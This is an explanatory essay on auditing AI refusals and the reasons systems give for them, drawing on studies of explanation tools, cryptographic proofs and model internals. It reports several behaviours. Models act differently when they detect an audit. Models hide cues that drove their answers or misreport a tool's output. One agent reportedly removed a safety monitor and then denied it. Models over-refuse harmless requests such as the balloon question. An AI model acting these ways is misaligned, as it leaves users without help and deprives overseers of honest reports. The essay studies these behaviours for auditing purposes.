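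An auditor can be misled even when it runs the explanation software itself. Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, make many altered copies of an application and estimate which features matter from how the model's answers change. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) noticed that the altered copies often don't resemble real applications. They built a classifier that guesses whether each case is real, then decides the cases it judges real purely by race and the rest by an irrelevant feature.

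They tested it on the records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. LIME ranked the irrelevant feature first in every test case, and SHAP did so in 84%. The version built to fool LIME still decided every real case by race, while the version built to fool SHAP did so in 91%. An auditor's test cases therefore need to look real. Swapping in another customer's values helps, but an unlikely combination of values could still reveal that the case is a test.

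### Pooling many explanations

Customers could pool their decisions and explanations to look for contradictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculated how many decisions and explanations this would take. They treat each explanation as a simple rule that should hold for a region of similar cases. Checking the rule requires decisions on other cases in that region, and when a model uses many features, the region can be tiny. If it contains one applicant in a million, a pool of 10,000 other applicants has about a 1% chance of including anyone from it.

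The researchers proved that the number of cases needed can become impractically large, and concluded that an auditor needs more access to the model than customers have. A dealer's price check is much easier to audit from outside. It depends mainly on one number, the price move, so a client who sends many requests soon has plenty of comparable ones.

### Proving where an explanation came from

Le Merrer and Trédan suggested cryptography as a remedy. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) built a system in which a lender must commit to one model before it receives applications. The lender publishes a string computed from the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The string doesn't reveal the weights, but it prevents the lender from secretly using different ones later.

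With each decision, the lender sends a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets the customer verify that the lender ran LIME correctly on the committed model, without seeing the weights. The system generates LIME's altered copies of the input from two random numbers, one from the lender and one from the customer, to keep a dishonest lender from choosing copies that produce a convenient explanation.

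With standard LIME, the proofs took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. The neural networks had only two layers of 16 units, and the data had at most 23 features.

This blocks the bouncer's trick, because the lender can no longer explain one model and decide with another. But Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop a lender from training a model to produce innocent explanations. For example, a lender could commit to the whole of a classifier like the one Slack and colleagues built, run LIME on it correctly and send a valid proof of a misleading explanation. Yadav and colleagues suggest that preventing this would require the lender to also prove how it trained the model.

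### Hiding the audit

A lender might also change its decisions when it recognises an audit. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements on its platforms, then ran the same searches and deleted the results.

In an ordinary audit of 400 decisions, half from each of two groups, a company can hide a one-point gap in approval rates by changing only two answers. Godinot and colleagues propose that the company first record its decisions on a much larger set, such as 2,000 cases. The auditor then uses a cryptographic method to read 400 of them without revealing to the company which ones. To hide the gap, the company must falsify answers across the whole set, which makes it more likely to change one that the auditor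 can check against a known true answer.

In calculations based on three datasets, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection. However, the calculations use a number of changes that would be enough for the company to pass, and a skilful company might need fewer. The method also assumes that a regulator can impose the procedure and has some true answers that the company can't identify. That secrecy matters because, as *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proves, a platform that knows what the auditor already knows can always appear both fair and honest.

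This procedure checks the lender's decisions but doesn't check its reasons. An auditor could add matched pairs like Ana and David to the large set, and the lender wouldn't know which pairs the auditor would read.

### Reasons written by a language model

A hidden audit could compare how often a chatbot refuses different groups, but it wouldn't test the reasons the chatbot gives. ExpProof can't test them either, because it verifies a defined calculation and a chatbot's reason is just more text from the model.

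Cryptographers can now prove that a particular language model produced a reply, and the time this takes has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cited an estimate of 18 days to prove a reply of 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), plus 23 days to generate the commitments. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents. The proof applies to a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, so the company would have to serve that version to its users. That version's most likely next token matched the original model's 86.3% of the time. Repeated proofs would also leak the weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. Solberg describes another system, Anthropic's FlashProve, that keeps the weights hidden but by default checks only one token per proof.

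A refusal may also depend on instructions that the user can't see. Under the design in *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), the company commits to its hidden prompts as well as its weights. A retailer's instruction not to discuss rivals would stay secret, but the company couldn't quietly replace it for one customer. The design's first version doesn't cover separate filters, although a company could commit to those as additional models. By default, it also accepts replies in which just under half the tokens break the committed rule for choosing them, so a false one-sentence reason could pass.

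Even a proof that covered every token would show only that the model wrote the reason, not that the reason was true. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted text into a model's reasoning to make it leave an expected item out of its answer. In one example, Einstein appeared in about 99% of answers without the inserted text. With it, the model omitted him and wrote a fabricated explanation that he did most of his work before the 20th century. A proof of the model's computation would still be valid, because the model did write that explanation.

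These proofs could still help an auditor who sends a chatbot two nearly identical requests and gets different answers, because they can rule out that the model or hidden prompt changed between requests. Sable also ties the model's random choices to a number supplied by the client, so the company can't keep generating replies until it gets a convenient one.

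## What reasons do AI systems give for refusing, and what causes the refusal?

Cryptography can establish that a model wrote a particular reason, but an auditor also needs to know which reasons models tend to give and what makes them refuse. Li and colleagues catalogued the reasons in a study of 16 models. Other researchers have looked for the causes inside models, and their findings only partly match the stated reasons.

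### The reasons models give

Li and colleagues took 132 of their 200 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of requests for testing refusals, and 68 from a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The prompts covered 14 kinds of harm. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Qwen produced 3,200 responses. Two of the researchers coded 100 of these by hand and agreed on every stated reason. GPT-5.5 then coded the full set.

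The models complied fully or partly 21% of the time. In 77% of cases they replied without providing what the user had asked for, and in most of the rest a filter blocked the request. The table divides the 77% by stated reason, with invented examples.

| Stated reason | Share | Example | What it claims about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 70% | "Counterfeiting is illegal and harms people." | The request is wrong |
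| None | 23% | "I can't help with that." | Nothing |
| Policy | 6% | "My guidelines don't allow this." | A rule forbids it |
| Inability | 1% | "I have no access to that database." | The system lacks the means |

Individual models differ widely from these averages. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Two Llama models also usually gave no reason. Li and colleagues suggest that cruder safety training may explain the older models' stock replies.

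The two smallest shares are rough estimates. GPT-5.5's labels matched the researchers' own coding for 72 of 77 refusals, an error rate of about 6%, which is as large as the whole policy category. The inability category would probably also be bigger with ordinary requests, since a chatbot is more likely to lack the means to look up a train time than the means to write a threat.

The researchers coded only the text of each reply, so their results don't show how many of the reasons were true. An ethical reason is especially hard to prove false because it is mainly a statement about the request. Counterfeiting, for example, is illegal whether or not that caused the refusal. A policy reason is riskier for a company to fake because it implies that a rule exists, and someone with access to the company's rules can look for it.

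The same refusal can also have both a policy reason and an ethical reason. Companies base many of their safety rules on ethical judgements, and a model trained on those rules may cite the judgement without mentioning the rule. Li and colleagues classify a reason as policy when the model places responsibility on the company, and as ethical when it places responsibility on the user for having asked.

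### Causes inside the model

When a chatbot answers without reasoning first, its opening words, such as "Sorry, I can't" or "Sure, here is", usually show whether it will refuse or comply. Researchers can therefore look for the cause of a refusal in the chatbot's internal activity just before those words.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) studies refusal in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable idea. The researchers found one group of features that responded to harmful content and a separate group tied to refusing.

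To test whether the harm features drove the refusal features, the researchers weakened the harm features. This suppressed the refusal features at a rate of about 50% in both models, compared with 5% and 19% when they weakened random features. They also compared seven kinds of harmful request. Some features mattered for only one kind, such as violence or drugs, but a small set shared by all seven had much more influence on whether the model refused. The researchers think the features specific to one kind of request trigger this shared mechanism.

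This gives some support to the ethical reasons that models often give, since something like a recognition of harm helped cause the refusals. But a harm feature may respond to a single word, such as "bomb", without the model taking the user's purpose into account.

A single word can affect whether a model refuses a harmless request. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on typical safety examples, in which a stock apology is followed by an explanation. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the model replied that it couldn't provide information on anything that might cause harm, and advised caution when handling balloons.

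Kim and Kim traced part of the problem to the stock apology. They trained other copies of the model on the same examples with the apology removed, leaving only the explanation. On one test of harmless requests that contain alarming words, these copies answered 71%, up from 39%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. They conclude that repeated apologies in training teach a model to link refusal with superficial wording.

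The balloon reply gives an ethical reason, but the request involved almost no harm. A more faithful reason would have been that the question resembled ones the model had learned to refuse. That answer would also have been more useful to a user, who could then have asked again with "inflate".

The stated reason can also differ from the cause when a system claims not to know something. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, 784 factual questions. The model declined to answer 147, all about facts later than its training data. On earlier facts, it gave 156 wrong answers and never declined.

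| Questions about | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events before the training data ended | 140 | 156 | 0 |
| Later events | 95 | 246 | 147 |

When this model said it didn't know, it was probably right. But not knowing can't have been enough to make it decline, or it would also have declined some of the 156 questions about earlier events. Kazei concludes that the refusals followed a cue about dates, since nearly every question about later events named a year. The date wasn't enough on its own either, because the model still attempted 341 of the questions about later events.

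Kazei also used each model's internal state before its first word to predict whether it would decline or give a wrong answer. These predictions were more accurate than the best prediction from the question alone, by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B, the advantage on this test was too small to distinguish from noise. So in at least two of these models, the refusal had begun to form before the model wrote anything.

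### When the model reasons first

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, so its refusal could be determined at any point in that text. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, gave four open reasoning models 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and others borderline. Each model wrote five chains of thought per prompt and five answers per chain. The researchers scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

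Suppose a model refuses all five times after one chain and complies fully all five times after another. The ten scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, but the scores after each chain don't vary. The request was the same throughout, so the difference must come from the chain.

In all four models, the scores varied less once the researchers fixed the chain of thought. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation of the scores after a given chain was 0.003, so the answer was almost certain by the time the reasoning ended. The method can't locate the cause when a model refuses a prompt every time, because there is no variation to explain.

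The researchers then looked for the point at which the outcome was settled. For two of the models, they picked 32 prompts on which different reasoning chains led to different outcomes. They cut each chain off after every sentence and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became clearer gradually as the reasoning went on. In a small model trained on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined the outcome.

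For example, one opening sentence about a request for help with identity theft led the small model to refuse in all 15 trials, while another with nearly the same meaning led it to comply almost fully. A second small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output responded to the sentences in broadly the same way, so both may have learned the association from the larger model.

Neither of those two sentences contained a reason for refusing. If the model then told the user that identity theft hurts people, that would be true, but it was also true in the trials where the model complied. The refusal required both the harmful request and the wording of the first sentence, and the user would hear only about the harm.

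Written reasoning is therefore only part of the cause of refusals in these models. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that refusal in one of the same small models depended on both the model's internal activity and its chain of thought. An auditor who reads the chain of thought sees text that helped produce the refusal, which is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. But the wording of the first line may have mattered most, and the later arguments may have had no effect.

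### Reasons that come after the refusal

If a chatbot writes "I can't help with that" and then explains why, the explanation comes too late to have caused the refusal. It may still be accurate, since in the models Yeo and colleagues studied, the same harm features could have shaped both the refusal and the explanation. But the balloon reply shows that a model can produce a fluent moral explanation when there is nothing to object to. An auditor can't tell these two cases apart by reading the explanation, so they have to change the suspected cause and see whether the answer changes.

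When Kim and Kim moved the stock apology from the start of each training example to the end, so that the explanation came first, the model answered 60% of the harmless requests that sound alarming, up from 39%. Perhaps a model that has to write its reason first is less likely to refuse when it has no good one. The experiment doesn't prove this, because the change may only have weakened the link between the apology and certain words.

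A model's private reasoning can also contain a different kind of reason from the one in its reply to the user. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to consult safety policies in its chain of thought. When the model was asked for help setting up a drug laboratory, its reasoning classified the request as disallowed content and cited a policy on illicit behaviour. A reply that mentioned only the dangers of drugs would have been true but left out the policy.

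These experiments used open models, most of them small, because researchers need full access to make such changes. The companies' largest models may work differently.

### Causes outside the model

Some refusals have causes that don't appear in the model's reasoning. In Li and colleagues' study, for example, filters blocked some of the requests. A filter may stop a message before the model receives it, in which case any reason the model later gives the user would be a guess.

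A company could also pass a request to another model without telling the user. The stated reasons might then change even though the request and the company's rules had not. A user moved from GPT-4o to one of the newer models in the study would probably start getting moral explanations instead of bare refusals. Changing a model's settings can also affect the reasons it gives. When Li and colleagues switched on reasoning in Qwen3-32B, the share of its refusals without a stated reason fell from 18% to 9%, though they found no consistent pattern across models.

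Instructions from the company that deploys a model are equally hard to see. These include the retailer's instruction that its shopping assistant not discuss rivals, and any hidden instructions an AI developer adds to its own chatbot. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to further transparency when it significantly changes a model's behaviour through system messages (instructions placed ahead of the conversation) or because of local laws. It encourages developers who build on OpenAI's models to do the same but does not require it, because this "may not make sense in all cases". The retailer could therefore keep its instruction secret.

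Governments can cause refusals too. The EU's ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images gives developers a legal reason to train image generators to refuse requests for them. A generator might describe such a request as harmful without mentioning the law. Few people would object to the omission, since the harm is real and the law is public. It would matter more if a government had privately asked for refusals on a political subject, because users who were given an ethical reason would not know who had made the decision.

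Stored information about the user may also cause a refusal. A chatbot might refuse to answer a chemistry question because of something the user wrote months earlier, but give a reason that refers only to the question. The user might rephrase the question several times without learning that an old conversation caused the refusal.

### What developers promise

Anthropic's constitution lets Claude withhold its reasons for declining a task if it judges this "prudent", but Claude must still make clear that it is declining. The passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes also says that when Claude takes on a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. It shouldn't hand over deliberately poor work while implying that it can do no better.

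The word "prudent" gives Claude wide discretion. It clearly covers withholding the details of a weapons filter, and it might also cover withholding a reason because a shop wants to keep customers from comparing prices. The passage doesn't distinguish between the two. But it only permits Claude to keep its reasons to itself, so a model that invents a technical fault goes beyond that permission, even if it openly declines the task.

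OpenAI replaced its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and described the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new edition rests on five values, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) lists honesty and transparency as one of them. A fabricated reason for a refusal would be hard to reconcile with that value, while giving no reason would be honest but less transparent.

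The new rules on context are relevant to refusals caused by stored information. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants its models to answer fully and correctly when users ask how context was used, and not to claim to have saved, deleted or forgotten something unless they know they have. Under these rules, the chatbot that turned down the chemistry question should admit that an earlier conversation played a part, but the user would have to think to ask.

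Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the two editions similar in philosophy and practice, with the order of authority essentially unchanged. Mowshowitz's main new complaint is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. A retailer's secret instruction could produce a difficult case, because the model has to keep the secret without misleading the customer.

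Both companies concede that their models may fall short of the rules. Anthropic warns in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document's ideals, and promises to be open about the differences, for example in its published model reports. OpenAI states that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. Constantin notes that a week before the new edition came out, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The agent gave a false account of its own conduct, though not of a refusal, so an auditor can't treat an honesty rule as evidence that a particular reason is true.

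### Withholding a reason and giving a false one

The main argument for withholding reasons is that they can help people misuse a system. If users knew which phrase had triggered a filter, someone seeking dangerous instructions could remove the phrase and try again. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their own detailed account of how models refuse might also help such people.

The reasons a system gives can also hurt the person it refuses. In the study, about 40% of refusals on suicide and self-harm condemned the request or the intention behind it. Li and colleagues worry that this may deepen the shame of someone already in distress, and they cite clinical guidance recommending a non-judgemental attitude. A refusal that offered support without the moral explanation might serve that person better, though the researchers didn't test how users reacted.

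But users who get no reason can't correct a mistake. The person with the balloon needs to know that the wording caused the refusal, and a customer refused because of a shop's secret rule needs to know that another service might help. Earlier research cited by Li and colleagues found that people consider brief refusals more frustrating and less useful than informative ones.

A company can often give a useful reason without exposing the details. "A safety filter blocked this message" identifies the part of the system responsible but not the phrase that triggered it. "The shop has asked me not to compare prices" reveals that an instruction exists, so the customer can go elsewhere. Similarly, currency dealers are expected to report whether a trade failed the validity check or the price check, but they need not publish their price tolerance in the same message.

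The argument for withholding reasons does much less to justify giving false ones. A system can already keep the details of its filter from an attacker by giving no reason. A fake technical error might waste some of the attacker's time, but anyone probing the system will try again and soon notice that only certain requests fail. An ordinary user is more likely to believe the error and wait for it to be fixed, as some of Barclays' clients may have believed in the weekend IT release.

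If a chatbot explains every refusal except those that come from a secret instruction, users will learn that an unexplained refusal comes from one. The company could avoid this by having the chatbot explain no refusals, but then the person asking about balloons would get no help either.

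## How can the stated reason for an AI refusal be tested?

A refusal that cites an obstacle implies that the system would have helped without it. An auditor can test this by removing the obstacle and repeating the request.

Suppose a shopping assistant refuses to compare kettle prices, saying, "I can't do that without the kettle's model number." To test this reason, an auditor starts a new conversation, so that the assistant can't see its earlier refusal and stick to it, and sends the same request with the model number added. As a control, the auditor also sends the request with an irrelevant sentence of the same length instead, such as "My kitchen has blue tiles." Because a chatbot's answers vary, the auditor sends each version 100 times.

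The next table gives invented results for three assistants. Each figure is the number of times out of 100 that the assistant compared the prices.

| Request | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| With the model number | 90 | 30 | 2 |
| With the irrelevant sentence | 3 | 29 | 2 |

Assistant A's reason holds up, because the model number made a large difference and the blue tiles made almost none.

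Without the control, Assistant B's reason would also seem correct. A rise from 2 to 30 is far too large to be chance, but the blue tiles had the same effect, so the missing model number can't explain it. Perhaps the assistant refuses very short requests. Any edit changes a request's length and wording as well as its content. Wording alone can cause a refusal, as when a model declined to explain how to blow up a balloon.

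### When nothing changes

Assistant C refused whatever the auditor added. It may have invented its reason, or it may have needed the model number and also had a second reason to refuse, such as the retailer's instruction not to discuss rival shops. To find out which, the auditor has to add the model number and also remove the instruction.

| Retailer's instruction | Model number | Comparisons if the number never mattered | Comparisons if either obstacle was enough |
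|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Missing | 2 | 2 |
| Kept | Given | 2 | 2 |
| Removed | Missing | 95 | 3 |
| Removed | Given | 95 | 95 |

The stated reason was fabricated if the number never mattered, and true but incomplete if either obstacle alone was enough to cause the refusal. A customer can't remove the retailer's instruction, so they see only the first two rows, which are the same in both cases.

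The customer may still learn something from the assistant's next replies. If the assistant gets the model number but then asks for the kettle's colour, and then for its voltage, the customer can reasonably suspect that none of these is the real obstacle. Similarly, a bouncer who turns someone away for wearing white shoes must let them in or find another excuse when they return in black ones.

This test works only if the auditor can remove the stated reason from the request. A refusal like "I can't help with that" gives no reason to remove. Ethical reasons, the most common kind when people make harmful requests, are also hard to test this way, because removing the harm usually turns the request into a different one. The auditor can edit a suspected cause instead. If the model explains how to "inflate" a balloon but refuses to explain how to "blow up" one, the wording caused the refusal, even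 if the model cited harm.

### A large trial of the edit test

Rastogi tested this method on six open models in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (September 2026). The study examined candidates that a model rejected while answering factual questions. It doesn't cover safety refusals, but the models gave the same kind of reason as the shopping assistant, that some information was missing.

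Each question came with four or six candidate answers and a short profile of each. The model picked one, then had to name a candidate it had ruled out and state what that candidate's profile lacked. One question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama 3.1 8B chose an Indian film, *Nootrukku Nooru*, and ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*, giving as its reason that the film's profile didn't mention the director's death.

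Rastogi then asked the model again under five conditions. The sentences added to the profile came from elsewhere in the dataset, with the candidate's name swapped in. They didn't have to be true, because the model's only stated reason for refusing was that the profile left something out.

| Sentence added | Profile edited | Llama's new choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| The director died in 2010 | *The Hole in the Wall* | *The Hole in the Wall* |
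| An irrelevant sentence of similar length | *The Hole in the Wall* | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| The director died in 2010 | A third film the model hadn't mentioned | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| The same irrelevant sentence | The third film | *Nootrukku Nooru* |

In this example, the answer changed only when the missing fact was added to the profile described as incomplete in the refusal. Rastogi set every model to choose its most likely next word, so that an unedited question should get the same answer twice. The answers matched in all 1,264 repeats.

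Rastogi ran the full experiment three times. Run A used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B with four candidates per question. Run B used three other models with four candidates, and Run C used the first three models with six. In the table below, "25 to 7" means that in 25 cases only the first edit made the model switch to the edited candidate, and in 7 cases only the second did. The p-values are corrected for the fact that Rastogi made twelve comparisons, one of which might succeed by luck.

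| Comparison | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, rejected candidate | 25 to 7 (p = 0.021) | 10 to 6 (p = 1.0) | 32 to 15 (p = 0.149) |
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, third candidate | 17 to 6 (p = 0.243) | 13 to 4 (p = 0.245) | 22 to 5 (p = 0.017) |
| Irrelevant sentence, rejected against third candidate | 19 to 9 (p = 0.349) | 11 to 9 (p = 1.0) | 36 to 9 (p = 0.0008) |

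The main result is the 25 to 7 in Run A, an odds ratio of 3.57 (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 8.26). It holds when any one of the three models is left out.

That ratio makes the effect sound bigger than it was. Run A had about 380 usable comparisons, and in roughly 350 of them the two sentences had the same effect. Supplying the missing fact produced a net 18 extra switches, or just under 5%. The other 95% of the models' stated reasons may still have been true, because the problem of the second sufficient reason applies here too. The models had usually picked the right answer in Run A, and filling a gap in a rival's profile shouldn't make a model abandon a correct answer.

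### What failed in the trial

Rastogi designed the experiment mainly to detect an effect at the third candidate. If having a date of death in a profile really affects a model's choice, adding one should also help a candidate the model never mentioned. No run found both this effect and the effect at the rejected candidate. In Run A, the comparison for the third candidate fell short, at 17 to 6. In Run C, it succeeded, but only because of Mistral, and the effect at the rejected candidate fell short.

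The main result didn't replicate on the three new models either. They switched so rarely that Run B can't show whether the effect is weaker or absent. All three models belong to the Qwen family or build on it.

The strongest result in the table, from Run C, is unrelated to the stated reason. The same irrelevant sentence led the model to switch to the rejected candidate far more often than to the third one. The rejected candidate tends to be the model's second choice, so a small disturbance may be enough to change the answer. Without this control, an auditor could have counted many of those switches as evidence that the stated reason was real.

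The control sentences matched the length of the sentences with the missing fact but usually read less naturally, so the comparison wasn't fair. In the film example, the control described a 1921 film as a season of Chilean football. When Rastogi looked only at the third of cases where the two sentences were closest in fluency, the odds ratio in Run A fell to 2.00, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.099. Someone testing a chatbot's refusals should therefore choose a control that a customer might plausibly write.

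Rastogi's scoring program also made errors at first. A model often named its choice and then explained which candidate it had ruled out, and the program recorded the rejected candidate as the choice in 17.1% of the responses where this could be checked. Without the correction, six comparisons would have passed instead of four. A program that searches for "I can't" could misread refusals in a similar way, since models sometimes announce a refusal and then do what the user asked.

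### False complaints and sincere mistakes

In about 32% of the models' specific complaints, the fact described as missing was in the profile. A reader can catch these errors by comparing the complaint with the text, without sending a second request. A customer can do the same if an assistant asks for a model number that was already in the message.

A refusal can cite something false and still give the assistant's real reason. For example, the assistant might overlook a model number in the request and refuse because it treated the number as missing. An auditor could test this by repeating the number more prominently. If the assistant then helps, but still refuses when the auditor instead adds a control sentence without the number, it probably did overlook the number.

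Models also give reasons more often when asked. In an early test on 40 questions, three models explained what a rejected candidate lacked in 20.8% of cases without prompting and in 72.5% when Rastogi asked. Their accuracy was almost the same either way, at about 68%, so a reason that a chatbot gives only when asked may not have been part of its decision.

A deeper limit of the edit test is that the second request leads to a new decision. If the new fact changes that decision, the model is now sensitive to the fact, but the original decision may have had another cause. Rastogi concedes that whether the stated reasons caused the original choices "is still unknown", and compares the models to people in a psychology experiment in which experimenters handed participants a photograph of a face they had not chosen. At most 26% noticed, and the rest explained why they had preferred it.

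### Planting the cause

An auditor can add a cue that changes the system's answer, then check whether the explanation mentions the cue. Because the auditor introduced the cause, they don't have to guess at it.

Suppose an assistant handles 500 refund claims and refuses 20. An auditor then adds the line "Refunds are costing us a lot this quarter" to its hidden instructions, and the assistant refuses 120 of the same claims. The line therefore caused about 100 refusals. If 30 of the replies mention the cost of refunds, the assistant disclosed the cause in about 30% of the refusals the line produced. Dividing by all 500 claims would give a meaningless 6%, because the line didn't change the decision on most of them.

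In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues used planted cues to study chains of thought. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), they found that models could use their written reasoning to rationalise answers that came from superficial cues in the prompt.

Anthropic later tested reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic found the models often concealed factors that had clearly influenced their answers.

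Reasoning models still seem more open than ordinary ones. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, but that study used only one type of cue, a hint that exploits a model's tendency to agree with the user. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard tests without planted hints, for example by checking whether a model argued for the same answer to two contradictory questions. Reasoning models did better in that study too, but were "still not entirely faithful".

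*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment, in which a cue hidden from the user overrode the user's request. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number when asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100. When the researchers added a line of code to the hidden instructions that implied a reward for even numbers, the model almost always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. The researchers warn that this behaviour was brittle, so small changes to the prompt might remove it. The model also gave no reason for its answer, rather than a false one. Still, a retailer's secret instruction could affect an assistant in the same way.

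### What a planted cue can prove

A planted cue tests how honest a system's explanations are in general. The result helps an auditor decide how much to trust the reason a particular customer was given for a refusal, but it can't establish why the system refused that customer.

For example, suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a secret instruction caused a refusal. The stated reason doesn't mention one. If the system admits to such instructions 30% of the time, and never invents them, the chance that one was responsible is now

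(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%.

The auditor has learned very little from the fact that the system did not disclose a hidden reason. If the system disclosed such reasons 95% of the time, the lack of a disclosure would lower the chance that one exists to about 1%.

A faithfulness rate measured in one experiment may not apply to another kind of cause. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that faithfulness depends on how a cue reaches the model. An auditor worried about retailers' instructions should therefore plant the cue in the hidden instructions, since a model that admits to a cue in the user's message might not admit to one there.

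The auditor should also score the written reasoning separately from the reply. *Lie to Me* cites evidence that the reasoning may be the more faithful of the two, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) is about the gap between them in models with public weights. Customers usually act on the reply, so an admission that appears only in the reasoning may not help them.

Some researchers think these experiments make written reasoning look worse than it is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a post in 2025 arguing that written reasoning may be "highly informative despite 'unfaithfulness'". A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it, but it may need to write out the steps of a complicated plan, where a monitor could read them. This defence is less useful for refusals because their causes are often simple, such as an instruction to "never discuss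 rival shops", which a model can follow without reasoning at length.

Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates researchers measured on 2025 models may therefore overstate how informative current models' written reasoning is.

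### Reading the model's internal activity

If a model doesn't write down why it refused, an auditor may be able to find evidence of the cause in its internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Li, Damianou and colleagues tried this on a small model, Qwen 3-4B, which had to decide whether playlist requests to a music assistant were harmful or hateful.

They averaged the model's activity over unsafe requests and over safe ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction,

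*v* = *μ*(unsafe) − *μ*(safe).

At each step of the model's written reasoning, they measured how closely its activity aligned with *v*. They then inserted a flawed step halfway through. In some cases the activity soon returned to its previous course, which suggests that the model was not using its written reasoning. In others the change lasted for several steps, as expected if the model was using it.

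The evidence is weaker than it appears because the researchers had already sorted the cases by whether flawed reasoning made the model's answers worse, so a larger change in activity was to be expected in the cases where the answers changed. Still, the experiment gives auditors a reason to be careful with obvious refusals. If a model would have refused whatever it wrote, its reasoning may sound sensible but have had no influence on the refusal.

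With a direction like *v*, an auditor can check only for what they thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool that translates internal activity into ordinary text. One copy of the model writes a description of the activity, and a second copy reconstructs the activity from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. By the end of training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the original activity.

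This training doesn't check whether a description is true. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what thoughts the activity encodes, so the researchers have no correct answer to compare a description with and have to test it in other ways.

In the odd-number experiment, researchers applied the edit-and-ask-again test inside the model. The translations indicated that Claude knew even numbers earned a reward, though it never wrote this down. The researchers edited the translations to say that even numbers brought a penalty, then converted the edit into a change in the model's activity. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change in activity, which served as the control.

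In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 misled a user about where an answer came from. The user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so the user would have assumed that the tool had produced it. The translations suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before it used the tool and then relied on its own answer. A separate method, which traces how internal features affect the output, supported this.

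The translations also mentioned deception, but only when Claude gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. Regulators could make a similar judgement about Barclays' staff from their e-mails, but the staff wrote those e-mails themselves, whereas another model wrote the translations.

### How far to trust the readings

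The translations often contain false details, and did so throughout training. For a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a source that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several points in the text.

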